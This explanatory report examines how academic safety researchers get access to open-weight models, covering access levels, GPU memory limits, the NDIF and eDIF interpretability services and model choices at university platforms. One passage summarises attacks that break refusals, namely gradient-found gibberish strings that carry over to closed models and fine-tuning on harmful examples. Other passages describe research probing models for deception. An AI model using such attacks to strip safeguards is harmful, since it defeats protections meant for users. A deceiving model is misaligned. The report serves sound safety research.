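# Who decides which open-weight AI models academic safety researchers can study

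## What open-weight models are and what safety research needs from them

An open-weight AI model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Academic researchers who study why large AI systems behave as they do depend on such models because the companies behind the best-known commercial systems do not let outsiders examine those systems' internal computations. The largest open-weight models need more hardware than most university laboratories own. Researchers therefore often use shared computers run by a university, laboratory or computing centre, and someone has to decide which models those computers offer.

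A doctoral student might want to know whether a particular model with several hundred billion parameters internally distinguishes honest answers from deceptive ones. The developer has published the parameters, but her university has no machine that can run them, and the shared service she uses offers a fixed list of models that doesn't include this one. She can download the model and probably chat with it on a commercial website, but she cannot do the experiment, even though nobody has forbidden it.

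### Weights, activations and degrees of openness

A model's weights are the numbers, adjusted during training, that determine how it processes an input. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) describes them as capturing what the model has learned. The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines inference as the process by which a trained system generates an output from an input. During inference, a language model converts text into long lists of numbers and passes them through a stack of layers, each of which transforms them using its own weights. These intermediate numbers are called activations and, unlike the weights, they change with each prompt. After the last layer, the model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of a word), and a sampling rule picks one.

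Claude, from the American company Anthropic, is a closed model, which means outsiders can send it text and read its replies but cannot obtain its weights. The models of the Chinese company DeepSeek are open-weight. OLMo, from the Allen Institute for AI, is fully open. Its makers publish the weights, the training data, the training code, and checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved at intervals during training. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues, 2026) counts OLMo, Pythia and SmolLM among the most open models.

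In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out that most of the leading downloadable models, though often called "open source", are only open-weight, since their releases leave out the datasets and the training pipeline. They treat openness as a spectrum and note that a developer can publish a closed model's weights later but cannot recall weights that people have already downloaded.

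A separate vocabulary describes what a user can do with a model. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) adapted it from software security. With black-box access, a user can send inputs and read outputs. White-box access adds the weights, the activations, the gradients (which measure how a small change in each internal number would change the result) and the freedom to train the model further. Grey-box access covers everything in between. Casper and colleagues also coined two terms. "Outside-the-box" access gives a user information about how the developer built the system, such as its training data and internal test results. "De facto white-box" access lets a user run any procedure on a model's internals remotely without being able to copy the weights.

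### Four research tasks and the access each needs

| Research task | What the researcher must be able to do | Kind of model that allows it |
|---|---|---|
| Testing refusals | Send prompts in bulk and read the replies | Closed, open-weight or fully open |
| Finding an internal representation of deception | Read activations | Open-weight or fully open |
| Testing whether that representation causes behaviour | Change activations or weights during a run | Open-weight or fully open |
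| Tracing a behaviour to training | Search the training data and run earlier checkpoints | Fully open |

To test refusals, a researcher sends a model many requests it should refuse and counts how often it complies. This is a black-box test, which requires only sending text to the model and reading its replies. Bucknall and Trager (2023), in *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, classified 66 AI safety papers by the access each had used and interviewed 12 researchers. Of the 15 papers that evaluated models' behaviour, five had used only an application programming interface (API), which lets a program send prompts automatically. Interviewees thought plenty of useful work of this kind remained to be done. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) adds that black-box tests work on any type of model and measure the system as it would behave in practice.

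Testing a model's refusals with a finite number of prompts can reveal failures but can't prove that there are none. Casper and colleagues stress that because people choose the prompts, they tend to miss failures that no person would think of. Algorithms that follow a model's gradients find strings of apparent gibberish that break its refusals. Several of the most effective attacks on the closed models GPT-4 and Claude 2 came from running such an algorithm on an open model and then trying the resulting strings on the closed one. Training on a small number of harmful examples can also remove a model's safeguards almost entirely. So although black-box access is enough to start testing refusals, a researcher who wants to know how badly they can fail will soon want the weights.

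Looking for deception inside a model requires access to its activations. The usual tool is a linear probe, a small classifier that computes a score w·a + b, where a is the list of activations at one layer, and w and b are numbers that the researcher fits on labelled examples. A high score means "deceptive" and a low score means "honest". *Caught in the Act* (Boxo, Yoo and colleagues, 2025) trained such probes on open-weight Llama and Qwen models that had generated arguments for plausible but wrong answers to factual questions. The probes did no better than chance on models with 1.5 billion parameters, reached 70 to 80 per cent accuracy on models above 7 billion, and passed 90 per cent on versions trained for step-by-step reasoning.

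A team that could run only the smallest models would have concluded that there was nothing to find. But the experiment stopped at 14 billion parameters, so it cannot show what a probe would detect in a model thirty times that size, which is what the student wants to know. Arguing for a wrong answer is also narrower than deception as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines it, which involves systematically creating false beliefs in pursuit of some goal.

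Probes can provide evidence that prompts cannot. Casper and colleagues give the example of sycophancy, a model's tendency to pander to its user's opinions. To check whether a model treats conservatives and liberals the same, an auditor limited to prompts can only collect conversations in which it did. If a classifier could not distinguish the two groups from the model's activations, that would be stronger evidence that the model does not pander to users based on their politics. The strength of that evidence would still depend on the quality of the classifier, and Casper and colleagues concede that these methods are imperfect.

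A successful probe does not show that the model uses what the probe detected. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025), a review of research that explains models by their internal mechanisms, lists this as an open problem because probes detect correlations, and the correlated signal may play no part in producing the output. Boxo and colleagues repeatedly removed the direction a probe had found and searched again in what remained. They found 20 directions associated with deception in a 3-billion-parameter model and nearly 100 in larger ones, but the probes alone do not show which of these the model relies on.

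To find out, the researcher has to intervene. In an ablation, she sets part of the activations to zero or to their average value and checks how the answer changes. In patching, she runs the model on an honest prompt and stores the activations at one point, then runs it on a deceptive prompt and pastes in the stored values at the same point before the computation continues. If the model now gives the honest answer, the pasted activations are part of the cause. If the answer doesn't change, the result is harder to interpret, because another of those directions may carry the same information. She will need many such runs on many layers, and she must be able to change the model's activations as well as read them.

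None of the 25 interpretability papers in Bucknall and Trager's survey worked only through an API. Fourteen studied a model that the researchers' own organisation had built, nine studied openly available models, and two mixed their methods. Academics seldom build large models themselves, so in practice they depend on open weights for interpretability research.

The last task requires more than weights. If the student finds her representation of deception and wants to know where it came from, she would have to search the training data for text that might have taught it, and run the same probe on successive checkpoints to see when it appeared. One of Bucknall and Trager's interviewees, who studied how training on one behaviour affects others, said that without the data nobody can tell whether a worrying response is a real generalisation or a copy of something in the training set. Bucknall and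 Trager also describe an author who had attributed a model's odd behaviour to its training on human ratings. After publication, credible sources told him that the developer had not trained that model in this way, which made his explanations irrelevant. Michaelov and colleagues add that several training runs of one model, differing only in their random starting point, allow still firmer conclusions, but only a handful of fully open projects publish such runs.

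### What a result on a closed model can support

In 2023, Bucknall and Trager proposed that companies with closed models offer a "research API" that gives trusted outsiders only the access each project needs. A few months later, Casper and colleagues considered access for auditors. Michaelov and colleagues turned to ordinary scientific research and argued, for three reasons, that a researcher can draw very few conclusions from an experiment on a model she cannot inspect.

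Companies update the models in their products, sometimes without announcing it, and retire old versions, after which nobody can repeat experiments that used them. Michaelov and colleagues call this the versioning problem. On one test of recognising prime numbers, accuracy differed by up to 60 per cent between the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

A commercial product contains more than a model. The company may put hidden instructions in front of the user's prompt, filter the reply, or connect the model to a search engine or a calculator. When such a system refuses a dangerous request, an outsider cannot tell whether the model or a filter was responsible, which is a serious problem for a study of refusals. Some researchers call this the credit assignment problem.

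The remaining problem with closed systems is that researchers can't see some information, often including the probabilities the model assigns to words. Michaelov and colleagues use the example of a camper who has forgotten her pillow and fills an old sweater with something instead. To learn whether a model captures how the physical world works, a researcher compares the probability it gives to "leaves" with the probability it gives to "water". Knowing only the model's most likely word is not enough for this comparison. Asking the model which word makes more sense tests a different skill and tends to favour larger and more heavily fine-tuned models.

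For Michaelov and colleagues, whether a model is sufficient depends on the aim of the research. A closed model is good enough to show that some system can do a task, or to produce an answer that people can check for themselves, such as a mathematical proof. It is also the right model for studying how a product affects its users. It would be sufficient for comparing models only if companies gave guarantees that none currently gives, and it is not sufficient for studying internal mechanisms. An open-weight model fixes the version, separates the model from the product around it and exposes the internals, but they still rate it sufficient only "sometimes" for studying mechanisms, because of questions like the student's last one about training.

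Michaelov and colleagues argue persuasively that choosing open weights solves these problems, provided the user has enough computing resources. They acknowledge that many researchers don't, and reply that an inexpensive experiment is not worth running if nobody can rely on its result. That is fair, but the student still cannot run her experiment.

### Release and access

*Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between release, which determines whether a component of an AI system is available, and access, which is whether a particular person can use it. The paper divides access into resourcing (hardware and money), technical usability (skills, tools and interfaces) and utility (whether the component serves the person's purpose once it runs). A fully released model can therefore still be unusable for most of the people its release was meant to help.

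Their figures for Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta with 405 billion parameters, show the size of the gap. In its original format each parameter takes two bytes, so the weights alone fill 810 gigabytes. An Nvidia H100, a processor widely used for AI, held 80 gigabytes and cost about $25,000 in early 2025. Eleven H100s could load the model and the longest inputs required a twelfth, which brought the total to about $300,000 before servers, electricity and staff. A compressed version fitted on eight. Retraining all the weights took 3.25 terabytes of memory, or about forty H100s. By the same arithmetic, the largest model in the *Caught in the Act* experiments would need 28 gigabytes, so a single H100 could run it.

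When Bucknall and Trager conducted their interviews, much of the difficulty was that the weights of stronger models had not been released. Interviewees said that the best downloadable models were too weak to show the behaviour they wanted to explain, and seven of the twelve, all academics, said that the access available to them determined which projects they took up. One of them already found the largest open models too costly and complicated to fine-tune. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) puts advanced open-weight models only several months behind the closed frontier. University groups can now download the weights of very capable models, but running them is harder than getting them.

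In 2023 most interpretability research used toy models, but some of the researchers interviewed for Bucknall and Trager's report said that lack of access was not yet holding them back, because their methods were not mature enough for the largest models. A few months after the report appeared, Casper and colleagues could already cite attempts to apply such methods to large language models. Still, a small model may be enough for a study of how a method works in principle, so it would be wrong to assume that limited hardware kept every such study small.

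### Two meanings of "hosted"

A researcher who cannot run a model herself can use one hosted by someone else, but the word "hosted" misleads people about what that access includes. In early 2025, outside companies sold the use of Llama 3.1 405B for about $5 per million input tokens and $16 per million output tokens. For the price of lunch, the student could have put thousands of questions to a model that needed $300,000 worth of processors, but she could not have read any of its activations.

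Such services offer different levels of access. A chat page takes one message at a time and may add hidden instructions. A text API lets a researcher automate her questions, and some providers also return the probabilities of the words the model produced. A test like the one with the sweater needs the probabilities of words the researcher chooses, and Michaelov and colleagues know of no current closed model that supplies them. Neither a chat page nor a text API gives access to the layers between the model's input and output. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) concluded that the APIs of the time lacked the depth and flexibility needed for much outside research.

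A service for interpretability must let a researcher take the values at a chosen layer in the middle of a run, apply her own calculation, put the result back and continue the run. It must also return the values she asks for. Bucknall and Trager call this custom function insertion. Two public projects, the National Deep Inference Fabric in the United States and its European counterpart eDIF, offer researchers this kind of access to widely used open-weight models. It is close to the de facto white-box access that Casper and colleagues proposed for closed models, which by their account permits every white-box technique except copying the weights. That exception doesn't matter for an open-weight model, because the researcher can download the weights anyway. In principle, a well-built shared service could serve her nearly as well as her own machine, provided it ran her model and allowed the operations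 she needs.

### Who makes the decisions

*Model Access should be a Key Concern in AI Governance* (Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson, 2024) describes governing access as deciding which groups get what kind of access to which parts of a model, and under what circumstances. The paper addresses its recommendations to evaluation organisations, AI companies, governments and international bodies, but not to operators of shared research computers. That omission makes sense for closed models, since the company controls all access. Once a company has made the weights public, several other decisions still affect who can study the model, including those made by these operators.

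Developers first decide whether to publish weights, data and checkpoints, and they write the licence. An operator then picks the models that its machines will run and decides whether users can access the models' internals or only their text output. Research funders pay for the machines and award grants of computing time, called allocations, so they influence how large a model a public service can run and who gets to use it. Lawmakers and security authorities can bar a public institution from using a model even when a private citizen may download it freely. Researchers choose the research question and use whichever model they can get to run.

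## Why a shared service can keep only a few large models loaded

Before a model can run, its weights must be loaded from disk into the memory of graphics processing units (GPUs). GPU memory is far scarcer than disk space, so a computing centre can store hundreds of large models on disk but keep very few loaded at once. Researchers can experiment only on the loaded models.

### Memory for the weights

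One multiplication gives the minimum a model needs:

memory for weights = number of parameters × bytes per parameter

A billion parameters take 2 gigabytes (GB) when each is stored at 16 bits. Quantisation, storing each parameter with fewer bits, reduces this to about 1 GB at 8 bits and 0.5 GB at 4 bits.

| Model | Parameters | 16 bits | 8 bits | 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8 billion | 16 GB | 8 GB | 4 GB |
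| Llama 3.1 70B | 70.6 billion | 141 GB | 71 GB | 35 GB |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 810 GB | 405 GB | 203 GB |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 671 billion | 1,342 GB | 671 GB | 336 GB |
| A model with a trillion parameters | 1,000 billion | 2,000 GB | 1,000 GB | 500 GB |

Northeastern University developed the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), the American service for interpretability research. It runs on Delta, a publicly funded supercomputer at the University of Illinois. According to NDIF's *The Fabric*, the service's share of Delta includes H200 and A40 GPUs. In June 2026 NDIF reported one node (a single server) with eight H200s and six nodes with four of the older A40s each. Nvidia lists the H200 at 141 GB, so the H200 node has 1,128 GB of GPU memory.

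If the operator keeps the 70B and 8B models on that node at 16 bits, they take 157 GB and leave 971 GB. Either Llama 3.1 405B at 16 bits or DeepSeek-R1 at 8 bits would fit in the remaining memory, but together they need 1,481 GB. Moving the two small models to the A40 nodes wouldn't free enough room, because the two large models exceed the H200 node's total memory by 353 GB. Compressing the 405B model to 8 bits as well would bring the large models down to 1,076 GB, leaving 52 GB for everything they compute while they run.

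NDIF's list of models fits this arithmetic. It marked the 70B and 8B models "hot" and the 405B model and DeepSeek-R1 "warm", which suggests that the two smaller models stay loaded while the two larger ones load when someone needs them. The doctoral student's model, with roughly 420 billion parameters, would take 840 GB at 16 bits, so it would fit on the node only when neither of the larger models was loaded.

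DeepSeek-R1 uses only a fraction of its parameters for any one token, so it needs less computation than its size suggests. But all of its parameters have to stay in memory, because the next token may use a different fraction.

Models above a trillion parameters are even harder to keep loaded. *NDIF resilient ecosystem*, from Bau Lab, the research group behind the service, includes a diagram of many users' code running inside one shared model of that size. A one-trillion-parameter model would need two of NDIF's large nodes at 16 bits. At 8 bits it would fit on one, leaving 128 GB free, which is less than the 70B model occupies. The 8-bit limit for one node is about 1.13 trillion parameters. Nvidia's newer DGX B200 server has 1.4 terabytes (TB) of GPU memory, which raises that limit to about 1.4 trillion but can't hold a trillion-parameter model at 16 bits.

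### What an experiment adds

The weights are only the minimum a service must hold in memory. *Llama 3.1 405B*, the cloud company Vultr's description of the model, lists 126 layers and a hidden size of 16,384, so each layer passes on 16,384 numbers for every token. At 16 bits per number, that is 33 kilobytes per token per layer, or 4.1 megabytes (MB) per token across all the layers. Saving all these numbers would take 4.1 GB for a 1,000-token prompt and more than 500 GB for the longest input the model accepts, about 128,000 tokens.

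Most experiments need much less. A probe for deception might use one layer's activations at the last token of each prompt, which would come to about 330 MB for 10,000 prompts. The system normally discards a layer's activations once the next layer has used them, so the large figures arise only when a researcher asks to keep everything.

Long inputs need extra memory even if a researcher saves nothing. A language model stores some results from every earlier token at every layer, in a key-value cache, so that it doesn't have to repeat that work for each new token. The cache grows with the length of the text and the number of texts the model handles at once, so by Solaiman and colleagues' count, the 405B model needed a twelfth H100 for its longest inputs.

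Computing gradients takes more memory than just running the model. The system runs the model forwards, then works backwards from the result, and it has to keep the activations from the forward run until the backward run has used them. Retraining the weights also requires memory for a gradient for every weight and for the training algorithm's own records. Solaiman and colleagues put the memory for retraining the 405B model at 3.25 TB, which is eight bytes per parameter, four times what the stored weights take. A service with enough memory to run a model may therefore not have enough to retrain it, although it can still train small add-ons while the original weights stay fixed.

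Commercial operators allocate considerably more GPU memory than a model's weights occupy. Hugging Face, the company that runs the main public library of downloadable models, assigned four H100s to Llama 3.1 70B in one of its paid services, which gave it 320 GB for 141 GB of weights. It gave the 8-bit version of the 405B model eight H100s, or 640 GB for 405 GB of weights. A research service with fewer simultaneous users might need less memory, but the size of the weights alone is a poor guide to how many models will fit.

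### How NNsight and NDIF share one copy of a model

If ten researchers each loaded their own copy of Llama 3.1 405B, they would need 8.1 TB of memory. NDIF keeps one copy loaded and lets all of them experiment on it. *NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024) describes NNsight, a Python library on the researcher's computer, and NDIF, the service that runs the code she writes.

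One of their examples uses the patching technique from the previous section. The researcher has two prompts, "The Louvre is located in the city of" and "The Colosseum is located in the city of". She takes the activations for the word "Colosseum" at layer 5 of Llama 3.1 8B and pastes them over those for "Louvre" at the same layer. The model then completes the Louvre prompt with "Rome" instead of "Paris".

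She writes this in PyTorch, a widely used programming library for neural networks. Her computer needs only the names and shapes of the model's parts, not the weights. When her code refers to the output of layer 5, which doesn't exist yet, NNsight records the operation and returns a placeholder. She can use the placeholder in further calculations, which NNsight also records. She can check on her own machine that the shapes match before sending anything.

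The finished record is what Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues call an intervention graph. They write the model itself as a graph C = (V, A, E). V is the set of values, such as activations, and A is the set of operations that turn values into other values. E is the set of arrows that connect each operation to its inputs and its output. The researcher's code forms a second, much smaller graph, C′ = (V′, A′, E′), and two sets of arrows join it to the first:

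- getters, G ⊆ V × A′, which carry a value out of the model and into her code;
- setters, S ⊆ V′ × A, which carry her result back into the model.

In the Louvre example, a getter reads the Colosseum activations and a setter writes them to the new place. The combined graph must not contain a loop. For example, a researcher can't read a value at layer 40 and use it to change layer 5 in the same run, because the model has to compute layer 5 first.

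NNsight saves the graph as a text file and sends it to NDIF, where it joins the queue for the model she chose. NDIF splits a large model into pieces, called shards, across several GPUs. The first shard receives the graph and passes it to the others, and the model starts running. At each point where her graph connects to the model, the server performs her operations before continuing the computation. If a value she needs is spread over several GPUs, the server assembles it, applies her change and divides it up again. After the run, it removes her operations so the next user gets the original model.

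The server returns only the values she marked with a "save" command and deletes the rest as soon as no later step uses them. For the Louvre experiment, she might save only the model's final scores for the next word. She can also group many runs into one request, so she can train a probe entirely on the server and download the result.

Users can safely share one copy of a model because the service restricts them to a graph of known operations. Garçon, Anthropic's internal system for the same purpose, lets researchers run any code on the machine that holds the model. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues point out that this makes it unsafe for two people to share a copy, so each Garçon user needs a separate one. Popular programs for serving models, such as vLLM, let many users share a copy but return only the model's outputs.

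Sharing saves memory but not computing time. In the version that Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues tested, the server ran the model separately for each user, one at a time. When the researchers simulated between 1 and 100 users requesting activations from Llama 3.1 8B at once, the median response time rose roughly in proportion to the number of users. They planned to combine several users' requests into a single run. Until that works, a popular model may need a second copy in memory, which takes up room that another model could use.

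### How much time a loaded model saves

The usual alternative is a job on a supercomputer, in which a researcher has sole use of a machine for a limited period and loads the model herself. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues ran the same experiment in such a job, on a node with four H100s, and on NDIF. They timed how long it took to get the model ready and then to patch activations in a batch of 32 prompts. OPT is an older family of open-weight models from Meta.

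| Model | Getting ready: own job | Getting ready: NDIF | Patching: own job | Patching: NDIF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-125M | 0.6 s | 0.1 s | 0.02 s | 0.5 s |
| OPT-66B | 23.7 s | 0.4 s | 1.9 s | 2.7 s |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.0 s | 0.5 s | 0.3 s | 1.0 s |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 43.6 s | 0.7 s | 2.0 s | 2.4 s |

Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues write that remote execution on NDIF is faster for models with 3 billion or more parameters, but this is true only if the comparison includes the time to load the model. In their tables, the patching itself takes longer on NDIF at every model size, because the request and the results have to travel over a network.

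For Llama 3.1 70B, NDIF starts about 43 seconds sooner than a researcher's own node but takes a little under 0.4 seconds longer on each batch, so the private node would catch up after roughly 114 batches. NDIF therefore suits researchers who revise an experiment after each result, while a long experiment with a settled design might finish sooner on a private node. Many academics don't have that choice, and the comparison leaves out the time a supercomputer job can spend waiting to start.

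NDIF had loaded the 70B model before the test began, so the 0.7 seconds do not include loading time. If a model is not already in NDIF's memory, someone still has to wait for its weights to load. The ordinary job loaded about 3.2 GB per second. At that speed, Llama 3.1 405B would take a little over four minutes to load, and DeepSeek-R1, at 8 bits, about three and a half.

Petals, an earlier project, addresses the shortage of memory differently, by splitting a large model across volunteers' computers. Each computer holds a few layers and passes its activations to the next. To intervene on a layer, a researcher receives its activations, edits them on her own computer and sends them back.

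Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues installed private copies of Petals and NDIF on a server with a single GPU and a network connection of about 60 MB per second. The two were about equally fast at ordinary text processing, but a chart in the paper shows that NDIF was much faster at patching. The difference comes from moving activations over the network. One layer's activations for a 1,000-token prompt on Llama 3.1 405B come to 33 MB, so with Petals, sending them to the researcher and back on that network would take about a second for every layer she changed. With NDIF, the activations stay on the server unless she asks for them.

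### Loading on demand, and making a new model work

With on-demand loading, the service loads a model when someone requests it and removes another if there isn't enough room. NDIF offers this for both models and checkpoints. The student would need the checkpoints to trace her representation of deception back to training.

The first user then has to wait. Together AI, which sells access to open-weight models, calls this delay a cold start and warns customers that it is longer for larger models. The system has to load the weights, start the software that runs the model and prepare its cache, so the four-minute estimate for the 405B model is probably too low. Anyone using the model that was unloaded to make room also loses access to it.

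Even when there is enough memory for a new model, it may not work straight away. According to NDIF's 2024 instructions, an operator adding a model had to install a particular version of NNsight and use the same version of Ray, the program that distributes work between machines, on every node. NNsight can in principle handle any network written in PyTorch. But to spread a large model over several GPUs, NDIF has to replace the model's parts with versions that can be split between them, and a new architecture may contain parts for which nobody has written such a version.

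The researcher may also need to change her own code. One example in the NNsight paper changes three neurons in a named part of layer 16 of Llama 3.1 8B. A model that splits the equivalent part into dozens of small "expert" networks has no single component with that name. She would have to decide which experts to change and check which ones the model had used for her prompt.

Quantised weights create their own difficulties. In the simplest method, the software divides a weight w by a scale s, rounds the answer to a whole number and stores that. When the model runs, it works with

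ŵ = s × round(w / s)

which differs from the original by at most s/2. Eight bits allow 256 different stored values and four bits only 16, so the steps between them are much coarser. Each error is small, but it changes the activations, and later layers calculate with the changed activations.

Quantized weights are stored as packed integers with separate scales, so the service has to unpack them into ordinary numbers before a researcher can read or edit them correctly. Rounding also disrupts gradients with respect to the weights, because a tiny change in a weight usually leaves its rounded value unchanged. Software built for speed often merges several calculations into one, so an intermediate value that a researcher wants to read may never exist separately.

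A quantised model might give the same answers as the original even if a probe fitted on the original scores its activations differently. In *eDIF*, Heithoff, Kalogiannis and colleagues (2025) planned to study how quantisation affects activations, probe accuracy and causal tracing. Until someone measures the effect for a given model and method, a result from the 4-bit version is evidence only about that version. A researcher can run her experiment on a smaller model at both precisions to see whether the results agree, but this gives only indirect evidence about the large model.

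### What happened when a small university tried it

Heithoff and colleagues tested whether a European institution could run its own version of NDIF. They built eDIF, the European Deep Inference Fabric, at Ansbach University of Applied Sciences in Germany as part of a master's programme, and ran a pilot from 12 May to 25 June 2025. Their server had eight 48 GB Nvidia RTX A6000 GPUs, for a total of 384 GB of memory, about a third as much as NDIF's large node.

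Heithoff and colleagues advertised by email and on the chat platform Discord, and accepted 16 of the 29 researchers who applied, from seven countries. Applicants had to be based in Europe, work on interpretability and show that they were motivated to use the platform. Heithoff and colleagues write that whether the proposed experiments would run on their hardware, including whether the models were compatible and how many GPUs they needed, also played a decisive role, so the memory of one server helped determine whose research went ahead.

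Three models occupied the server for most of the pilot:

| Model | Parameters | GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 124 million | 1 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 8 billion | 2 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 70.6 billion | 5 |

The last two are Llama models that DeepSeek trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1, and are far smaller than R1. Together the three models used all eight GPUs, although their weights at 16 bits come to less than 160 GB, or about 41 per cent of the server's memory. Running the models takes up some of the rest, but much of it was idle because the software could not put two models on the same GPU. GPT-2 small, for example, needs about a quarter of a gigabyte but had a 48 GB GPU to itself. The team also had no tool for estimating how many GPUs a model would need, so it used trial and error. Better software could have made room for more small models on the same machine,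 but not for a 405B model, whose weights exceed the server's memory even at 8 bits.

Use of eDIF grew during the pilot and peaked at more than 700 requests in one day in late June. The server completed most requests, but models sometimes froze, and some crashed when spread over several GPUs. Downloading activations took up to 30 minutes. Participants mostly used GPT-2 and the 8B model and only occasionally the 70B model, which took up five of the eight GPUs. A rate of 700 requests a day averages about one every two minutes, a light load for a service whose typical experiment takes seconds, though Heithoff and colleagues regard the peak as a sign that the system can grow.

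The participants who gave feedback liked the service. They rated getting started and ease of use at 4.2 out of 5, and intuitiveness at 4.0. About half estimated that it saved them 10 to 30 per cent of their time, a third estimated 30 to 50 per cent, and one person estimated more than half. All of them wanted to keep their access. Heithoff and colleagues acknowledge that few people responded, and the percentages are consistent with a group of six. A handful of specialists found eDIF useful, which is encouraging for a student project but is little evidence of how well it would suit a larger group.

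The team also hosted Llama 4 Maverick, a newer model from Meta, on part of a computing cluster at Friedrich-Alexander University in Erlangen. The server there had eight AMD GPUs and 1,536 GB of memory, four times what they had in Ansbach. Adapting the code to AMD's processors took only minor changes, but the computing centre's rules were a bigger obstacle. For security reasons, the centre didn't allow the software that eDIF used to package its programs, so the team had to rebuild much of the installation. Jobs on the cluster also ended after a fixed time, whereas a shared service has to keep its models loaded between requests. A university may therefore own enough GPUs to run a very large model and still be unable to offer it as a permanent service.

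Participants asked for newer compact models, such as Qwen and Gemma 3, for larger and more varied models, and for a way to switch between models during a session. The team replaced models during the pilot when particular experiments required it, but all eight GPUs were in use, so adding one model meant removing another.

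## Who chooses the models at existing public research services

At public research services, the staff who run the machines usually choose the models, and they go about it in very different ways.

Indiana University runs a research cloud called Jetstream2, whose staff keep a dated record of the models they host in *Inference Service Overview*. American universities also share a network of computers called the National Research Platform (NRP), and its *Available Models* compares the models on the network. The Norwegian University of Science and Technology (NTNU) runs models on its own cluster. NHR@FAU is a computing centre at Friedrich-Alexander University in Erlangen, the university where the eDIF team hosted Llama 4 Maverick. It publishes its terms in *Request LLM API key & documentation*. Clemson University in South Carolina has the most detailed rules for retiring a model, which are in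 its own service guide, also called *Available Models*. NDIF is the only one of the six services built for interpretability.

| Service | Who selects | Stated reason for the choice | Can users ask for a model? | How users learn of a removal | Internals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jetstream2 | Staff | Newest and most capable open-weight models | They can send suggestions by support ticket or chat channel | Dated history and chat channel | No |
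| National Research Platform | Staff; users can also run their own | Keeping up with the best open-weight models | Yes, in a chat channel | "Deprecated" label; direct notice for registered research use | No |
| NDIF | Staff, with some loading on demand | None given in its introductory guide | On-demand loading, on unclear terms | Status page lists current models | Yes |
| NTNU | Staff | None given with the list | General help address | No notice for "demo" models | No |
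| NHR@FAU | Staff, mostly from models with a sponsor | Someone must pay for the hardware | Yes, if they sponsor it | Changelog and advance announcements | No |
| Clemson University | Staff | Balancing new models against long availability | Yes | One or two weeks' notice, with emails | No |

Only NDIF lets researchers read and change a model's activations. The other five provide only text APIs.

Few services have written criteria for deciding on a user's request. The University System of New Hampshire is an exception. Its staff consider business or research need, data security, compliance and whether the request fits the uses they support, according to USNH's *DeepThought*. But these criteria cover requests for commercial models, and the service's default model is Claude, which is closed.

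### Jetstream2's record

In November 2024 Jetstream2 offered one model, Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Instruct, which Nvidia had made by training Meta's Llama 3.1 further. Jetstream2's *Large Language Model Inference Service* gave two reasons for the choice. The model had the highest Chatbot Arena rating of any that a university could run itself, and at 8 bits it fitted on the service's single GPU with room for about 48,000 tokens of text. Jetstream2 was therefore relying on public preferences, because Chatbot Arena bases its ratings on the votes of website visitors who compare two anonymous replies and choose the better one.

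| Model | Added | Removed | Days available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 Nemotron 70B | Before 9 December 2024 | 9 December 2024 | Not recorded |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 9 December 2024 | 30 May 2025 | 172 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 29 January 2025 | 4 May 2026 | 460 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 72B | 15 February 2025 | 10 April 2025 | 54 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 10 April 2025 | 6 October 2026 | 544 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 27 August 2025 | Still offered | |
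| Muse Glimmer 30B | 27 August 2026 | Still offered | |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 28 August 2026 | Still offered | |
| Gemma 4 31B | 6 October 2026 | Still offered | |

Jetstream2 says only that the list changes because the state of the art "improves rapidly", and it gives no reason for removing any particular model. It records that Llama 4 Scout replaced Qwen2.5-VL, which looks like a straightforward upgrade because both models accept images.

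The removal of DeepSeek R1 is the hardest to explain. Jetstream2 added no models for the next 115 days, so it can't have removed R1 to make immediate room for another model on the list. It may have given the hardware to other users of the cloud, or R1 may have had too few users to justify running it. R1's size was probably a factor. The four current models run on six H100s and have about 208 billion parameters in total, less than a third of R1's 671 billion.

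Llama 4 Scout lasted ten times as long as Qwen2.5-VL, and a researcher choosing between models in early 2025 would have had little reason to expect that. Still, Jetstream2 is more open about its decisions than most services. It publishes exact dates, and in autumn 2026 it named two candidates its staff were evaluating, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next and GLM-5.3, so users had a chance to comment before the decision. NTNU lists GLM-5.3 at 753 billion parameters, which would make it larger than R1.

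Researchers with an allocation on Jetstream2 can also set up a virtual machine and install a model on it, which would give them access to internals such as activations. But according to Jetstream2, the models it hosts are too large for the GPU machine it uses for comparison. Researchers who need activations would therefore have to use a smaller model than those who need only text.

### NRP's labels and its changing list

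The National Research Platform's *NRP-Managed LLMs* describes a "rotating catalog" to which staff add models, and from which they retire them, as better open-weight models appear. Each model has one of three labels:

- **main** means that staff generally support the model;
- **evaluating** means that they are still testing it, and its availability or settings may change;
- **deprecated** means that they are retiring it.

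A separate "research" mark slows a model's removal. A group whose work depends on the model can ask for the mark in NRP's chat channel, and staff will then tell the group before removing the model. Users can also suggest new models there.

The National Research Platform's *NRP-Managed LLMs* listed 11 models in May 2026. Five were labeled "main", and all five also had the research mark. The other six were under evaluation. A November 2025 version also had 11 entries, but none of those models was still listed in May 2026.

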